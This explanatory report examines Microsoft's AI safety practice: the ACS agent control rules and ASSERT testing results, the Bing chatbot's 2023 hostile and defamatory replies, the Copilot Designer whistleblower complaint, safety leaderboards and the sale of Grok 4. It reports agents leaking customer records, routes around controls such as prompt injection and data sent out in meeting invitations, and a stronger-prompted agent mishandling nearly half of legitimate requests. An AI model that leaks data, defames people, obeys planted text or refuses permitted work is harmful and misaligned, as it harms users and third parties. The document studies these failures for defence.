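Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) lists five checkpoints: input, the language model, the agent's state, tool execution and output. Microsoft's more technical launch post lists eight. It splits the model and tool checkpoints into one before and one after each, adds one for start-up and one for shutdown, and has no separate checkpoint for state.

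The rules go in a portable file called a manifest. In Microsoft's example, an agent must not email outsiders. The manifest specifies the checkpoint just before a tool call, identifies the email tool and points to a rule written in Rego, an established language for access policies. When the agent tries to send a message, ACS passes the recipient's address to the rule. If the address is external, the rule returns "deny" and the software running the agent doesn't send the message. Other rules could allow an action, allow it with a warning or escalate it for approval. The same manifest produces the same decision in programs written in different languages, so a security team could write the rule once for all its agents.

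This is much stronger than telling the agent in its prompt not to email outsiders. An attacker's planted text may override the prompt, but it cannot override the ACS rule, because the rule runs outside the model. ACS is also designed to fail closed, blocking the action if a check breaks down, whereas Azure's content filter lets requests through when it is unavailable.

However, if the research agent can also invite people to meetings, it could send its notes to an outsider in an invitation, and a rule attached only to the email tool wouldn't stop it. ACS also relies on the surrounding software to supply the relevant facts. If that software hasn't tracked what the agent read, ACS can't block an email on the grounds that the agent has read a confidential document.

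### Testing again after adding a control

Microsoft recommends running ASSERT, adding an ACS control where the agent failed, and running the same tests again. In August 2026 it demonstrated this on a customer-support agent for an imaginary bank. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* reports two experiments, each comparing the original agent with one with stronger prompt instructions and one with an ACS control.

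In the first experiment, the agent needed verified authorisation before it opened or changed the records of sensitive customers. The bank's software enforced this for deposit accounts, but developers had later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records without connecting them to the check. ASSERT found the gap, and a single ACS rule covered all of these records. In the second experiment, customers pressed the agent by claiming authority they hadn't proved. No field in the data distinguished these requests from honest ones, so Microsoft used a classifier instead of a fixed rule.

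| Version of the agent | Missing authorisation: forbidden actions | Missing authorisation: legitimate requests mishandled | False authority: forbidden actions | False authority: legitimate requests mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 0% | Some | 27% |
| Stronger prompt | 6% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| ACS control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The second experiment is better evidence for ACS. The stronger prompt stopped the forbidden actions, but the agent then mishandled almost half of the legitimate requests. The classifier also stopped the forbidden actions, and the agent mishandled 27% of legitimate requests, the same rate as the original agent. Microsoft's text describes this as an improvement, though its own chart shows no change. That rate would still frustrate a lot of customers.

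The samples were small, with 72 test prompts in the first experiment and 120 cases in the second. The drop from 8% to 6% is a difference of one or two prompts, which a judging error could easily explain. Even zero failures in 72 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Microsoft built the agent and generated the tests with its own tool. It says the results illustrate the method and do not show how often real agents fail.

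*Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a September 2026 demonstration of a Microsoft add-on for the code editor VS Code. The add-on runs Clarity, ASSERT and ACS in sequence and then repeats the tests. Microsoft tried it on a billing-support agent that was supposed to serve one customer account at a time. The original agent disclosed another customer's full record in 12 of 40 relevant conversations (30%). After Microsoft added a rule that blocked any tool call for a different account, the leak rate fell to 5.9%, and the agent refused no legitimate requests in any of the four parts of the test set.

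The 5.9% is harder to interpret because no whole number of conversations out of 40 gives that figure, though 2 out of 34 would. The number of relevant conversations must have changed between the runs, even though the tests, the definition of a violation and the judge were supposed to stay the same. The remaining leaks are also odd, because the rule should have blocked every request for another customer's account. Either the agent had some other route to the data or the judge marked harmless conversations as leaks, and a developer would need to read the traces to find out which.

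## What have Boyd and Bird said about AI risk, and how do events compare?

Bird discusses AI's risks in much more detail than Boyd does. She argues that safety is part of whether a product works, while Boyd, in his years at Microsoft, presented it mainly as a reason for businesses to trust Azure. Events have supported some of their claims and undercut others, most clearly at the launch of the new Bing in 2023 and in Microsoft's decision to sell Grok in 2025.

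### Bird on safety and quality

People most often ask Bird how to balance safety against speed. In an undated Masters of Scale podcast, *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*, she called this a false trade-off. She argued that safety work delays a release when a company leaves it until the end. She also said that customers see an agent that strays from its task, or a chatbot that produces offensive text, as unfinished. In Microsoft's March 2025 interview *FYAI*, she described safety problems as "a measure of quality".

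If she is right, customers should push companies towards safety, and Bird says they do. She said so in an on-stage interview in San Francisco in December 2025, reported in Axios' *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says* (2025). The argument works best for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers or damage to their brand. It is weaker when someone else suffers the harm. For example, a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate gets what they asked for, and the harm falls on the classmate, who isn't a customer.

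Bird wants testing to come before release. On the podcast she said that Microsoft's AI Red Team gets new AI technology before the product teams do. But she also called evaluation "still one of the hardest problems", according to *‘Evaluation is one of the most important tools’* (Mukherjee, 2026). This is a significant admission, because a release decision can't be much better than the tests behind it.

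Bird also wants every developer to have safety tools, which she called "my entire life's goal". Her specialists can't work on every feature Microsoft ships. She advises startups to use existing tools for common risks and save their own effort for risks specific to their business. She is more cautious about the models themselves. Mukherjee reports that she values open innovation but wants companies to offer powerful models "in a more controlled way".

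Bird has said less about people's relationships with chatbots. In *Bird's eye view*, an August 2023 interview with CTech, she said Microsoft was working with researchers and linguists on when a chatbot may act humanlike and when that crosses a line, but she didn't say where the line was. On the podcast she warned that people tend to treat a machine they don't understand as an oracle. That was one of her objections to software that guesses emotions from faces, which Microsoft has withdrawn.

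### Boyd on access and customers' duties

Boyd announced the general release of the Azure OpenAI Service in January 2023, as SC Media's *Microsoft expands availability of Azure OpenAI Service* reported. Businesses still had to apply for access, although Microsoft spoke of "democratizing AI" in *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access*. They had to apply again for GPT-4 when it launched on the service that March. CentrumXP's *GPT-4 dostępny w Azure OpenAI Service* credits that launch to Boyd too. Microsoft promised to filter content and monitor for misuse, and it expected customers to follow a code of conduct.

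Boyd was more forthcoming in an interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, recorded soon after ChatGPT came out. He said his biggest worry about AI was making sure that people used it responsibly and that everyone benefited. He brought up bias in medical models without prompting. He also said governments would have to settle some questions, because "corporations will make different decisions". His example was facial recognition for police, which Microsoft did not offer but could not stop other companies from selling. This example shows a limit of Bird's argument about customers, since a police force that wants the technology can go to another company if one refuses to sell it.

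By December 2023 Boyd was mostly answering questions about competition. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft exec hints at new LLMs beyond OpenAI's*, he said that Microsoft and OpenAI had approached their models "with safety from the outset" and that customers could adjust the safety systems as they wanted. The interviewer asked about the recent crisis at OpenAI, whose leaders had apparently split over safety. Boyd replied that Microsoft could keep operating and that customers had other models to choose from. Asked whether Microsoft would soon drop its written warnings against high-stakes uses of the models, he said customers would grow more comfortable as they learned what to expect.

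He compared hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact, to misspeaking in conversation: "You correct it and you move on". The comparison suits a programmer checking suggested code, but not someone who has no way of knowing that the answer is wrong.

Microsoft quoted Boyd and Bird when it released Azure AI Content Safety as a separate product in 2023. Boyd talked about trust in the Microsoft brand and the wider range of customers the company could now serve. Bird said the classifiers had been essential to releasing chat features in Bing and GitHub Copilot. Both were promoting the product, but only Bird tied it to particular release decisions. Boyd said little about risk in these statements, and most of it was general.

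### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Boyd did not discuss catastrophic risk or loss of control in either of those interviews. CRN reported that when he joined Anthropic in 2026, he wrote that bringing "Powerful AI" to the world in a way that benefits everyone "will be so important". He had said something similar three years earlier, and the 2026 statement does not address how likely a disaster is.

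On the podcast, Bird said Microsoft was starting to prepare for models that could supply information about chemical or biological weapons. She said model developers should check for dangerous new capabilities, and platforms such as Azure should add guardrails and monitor for abuse. She wants people to stay in control of agents through testing, automatic checks and approval of high-stakes actions. These measures address agents that make mistakes or are manipulated by attackers. She didn't discuss systems that deliberately work around their overseers, which is what many researchers mean by loss of control. In March 2025, when Microsoft asked her about the next breakthrough and what it would mean for safeguards, she declined to predict one.

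At the end of the podcast, Bird said she didn't see "some existential risk for us". The host had asked what it means to be human in a world of AI, so she was probably talking about human identity, not extinction.

### The new Bing

Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. "We're going to move fast," Nadella told the audience. Bird also spoke on stage. According to VentureBeat's *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (2023), she said Microsoft had a responsibility to develop the technology properly and was "not starting from scratch". Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* also quotes her calling it "the most exciting and powerful technology I have ever touched".

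Within days, users began posting hostile conversations with the chatbot. *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, an Associated Press story published by NBC DFW, describes one in which the chatbot compared a reporter to Hitler and linked the reporter to a 1990s murder. In another, the chatbot, under the name Sydney, urged the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Microsoft said the chatbot replied in a "style we didn't intend" in sessions of 15 or more questions, but the Associated Press got defensive replies after only a handful of questions.

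Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous to treat this as a matter of tone, since the chatbot could defame people and leave them deeply disturbed. He was right that the problem was serious, but his claim that Microsoft had decided to remove the guardrails OpenAI had put on ChatGPT is harder to support. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), testers began attacking GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and did many rounds of testing on Bing itself before the preview. Microsoft also built extra classifiers for the chat feature. The Associated Press reporter saw one toxic reply disappear within seconds, followed by a fun fact about a cereal mascot, which suggests that a filter was working but acted slightly too late.

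On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day (TechHQ, *ChatGPT*). It later raised the limits to six and 60 (Tom's Guide, *Microsoft cracks down on Bing Chat sharing its feelings*). The chatbot also began ending conversations that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney" (South China Morning Post, *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*). These measures were crude and also stopped many harmless conversations, but Microsoft imposed the first limits within ten days of the launch.

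Bird told CTech that her colleagues had worked on the technology for a long time, "but it was not fully tested until it reached the users". She was happy with the outcome because they had fixed problems quickly. Microsoft had limited the preview partly to find faults before a wider release, so in that sense the plan worked. But Microsoft's own testing had missed something that ordinary users found in a week. A conversation of 15 questions is not unusual, and Microsoft admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people chatting with Bing for entertainment.

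Bing's chatbot still made false claims after its tone was fixed. In April 2023 ChatGPT falsely named the law professor Jonathan Turley as someone accused of sexual harassment, and Turley wrote a newspaper column about it. When the Washington Post looked into the story, Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's column as a source. Boyd's advice to correct the mistake and move on would not have helped a reader who had never heard of Turley. The link to a real article might even have made the answer more convincing.

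### The Copilot Designer complaint

In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones complained to regulators about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones said that the prompt "car accident" alone sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). He also listed violence, underage drinking and misuse of trademarks among the problems.

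Jones said he had spent three months trying to get the problems fixed. Microsoft first told him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. He then posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, and by his account Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board, asking the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer. Microsoft replied that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels".

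Within two days Microsoft had blocked prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder (2024). It also began warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations. A spokesperson said the company was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls, but Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reported that people could still trick the tool into making violent and vulgar images. Jones was most concerned about harmless prompts that produced harmful pictures, and blocking words was a poor way to catch those because the pictures themselves need to be checked.

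Jones said that ChatGPT used the same model without the same harmful results, because OpenAI had put different safeguards around it. If he was right, his complaint supports Bird's view that safeguards outside the model matter, and suggests that Microsoft's were weaker than OpenAI's. By the standard Bird later set on the podcast, Copilot Designer was an unfinished product. O'Brien does not connect Bird or Boyd with Microsoft's handling of the complaint.

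### Ranking models by safety

By 2025 Microsoft was selling models from so many companies that customers needed a way to compare them. Foundry already had a leaderboard that ranked models on quality, cost and speed. In June, Bird told the Financial Times that Microsoft would soon add a safety category, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*.

Microsoft released the ranking as a preview on 20 June. Liu (2025) explains the method in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft ranks models from lowest to highest attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The requests cover seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright. Customers can also see a chart of safety against quality, and separate scores for how well a model recognises hate speech and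 how much it knows about dangerous subjects.

The overall rank combines very different failures. A model that readily reproduces song lyrics could have a similar total to one that helps with weapons, so a careful customer would look at the separate scores for each group of harms. Liu concedes that no single public benchmark covers every kind of safety and that existing ones can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025), by the AI safety company Enkrypt AI, criticised the scores less than a month after the launch.

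Bird's plan led to working leaderboards, but in April 2026 Microsoft still labelled them a preview and advised against relying on them for production work.

### Selling Grok

Microsoft added xAI's Grok 3 to Azure in May 2025. The commercial reason was that a wider selection of models makes the platform more attractive to businesses, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval* pointed out. The risk was already visible, as Grok had recently cast doubt on Holocaust statistics, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft and xAI's Grok partner up*. Nadella had hurried the hosting of both Grok 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, according to Warren's *Microsoft Proceeds Cautiously with Grok 4 Rollout on Azure AI Foundry*.

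Microsoft handled the next version, Grok 4, differently. xAI released it on 9 July, days after the Grok chatbot praised Hitler on X. The Verge's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* reported that Microsoft's red teamers attacked the model throughout July and that an unnamed source called some early results "very ugly". *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that in August Microsoft offered the model only to selected customers in a private preview.

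Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available to Azure customers in September. In its announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI over the previous month to improve the model's "responsible design". It also tested the model for safety and turned on Azure AI Content Safety by default. Microsoft warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model", but did not include the test results in the announcement.

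Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), a technical description of the model, reported that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than the other models the company had evaluated and sold directly through Azure. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaks (direct prompt injection). Microsoft added that the model might cause kinds of harm that Azure AI Content Safety doesn't cover, and told customers to run their own evaluations before using it in a live product.

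The safety review delayed Grok 4's general release by about two months and produced an unusually frank warning, but Microsoft still sold the model. This fits Bird's description of Foundry, where customers use the information provided to choose among models that differ in quality, cost and safety. A bank with its own testers can probably use Grok 4 safely, but a small company may read the launch announcement, see that the filter is on, and never open the technical description.

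None of these accounts attributes the decision to sell Grok 4 to Boyd or Bird. Microsoft didn't say in the announcement or the technical description how badly a model would have to score for the company to refuse to sell it.
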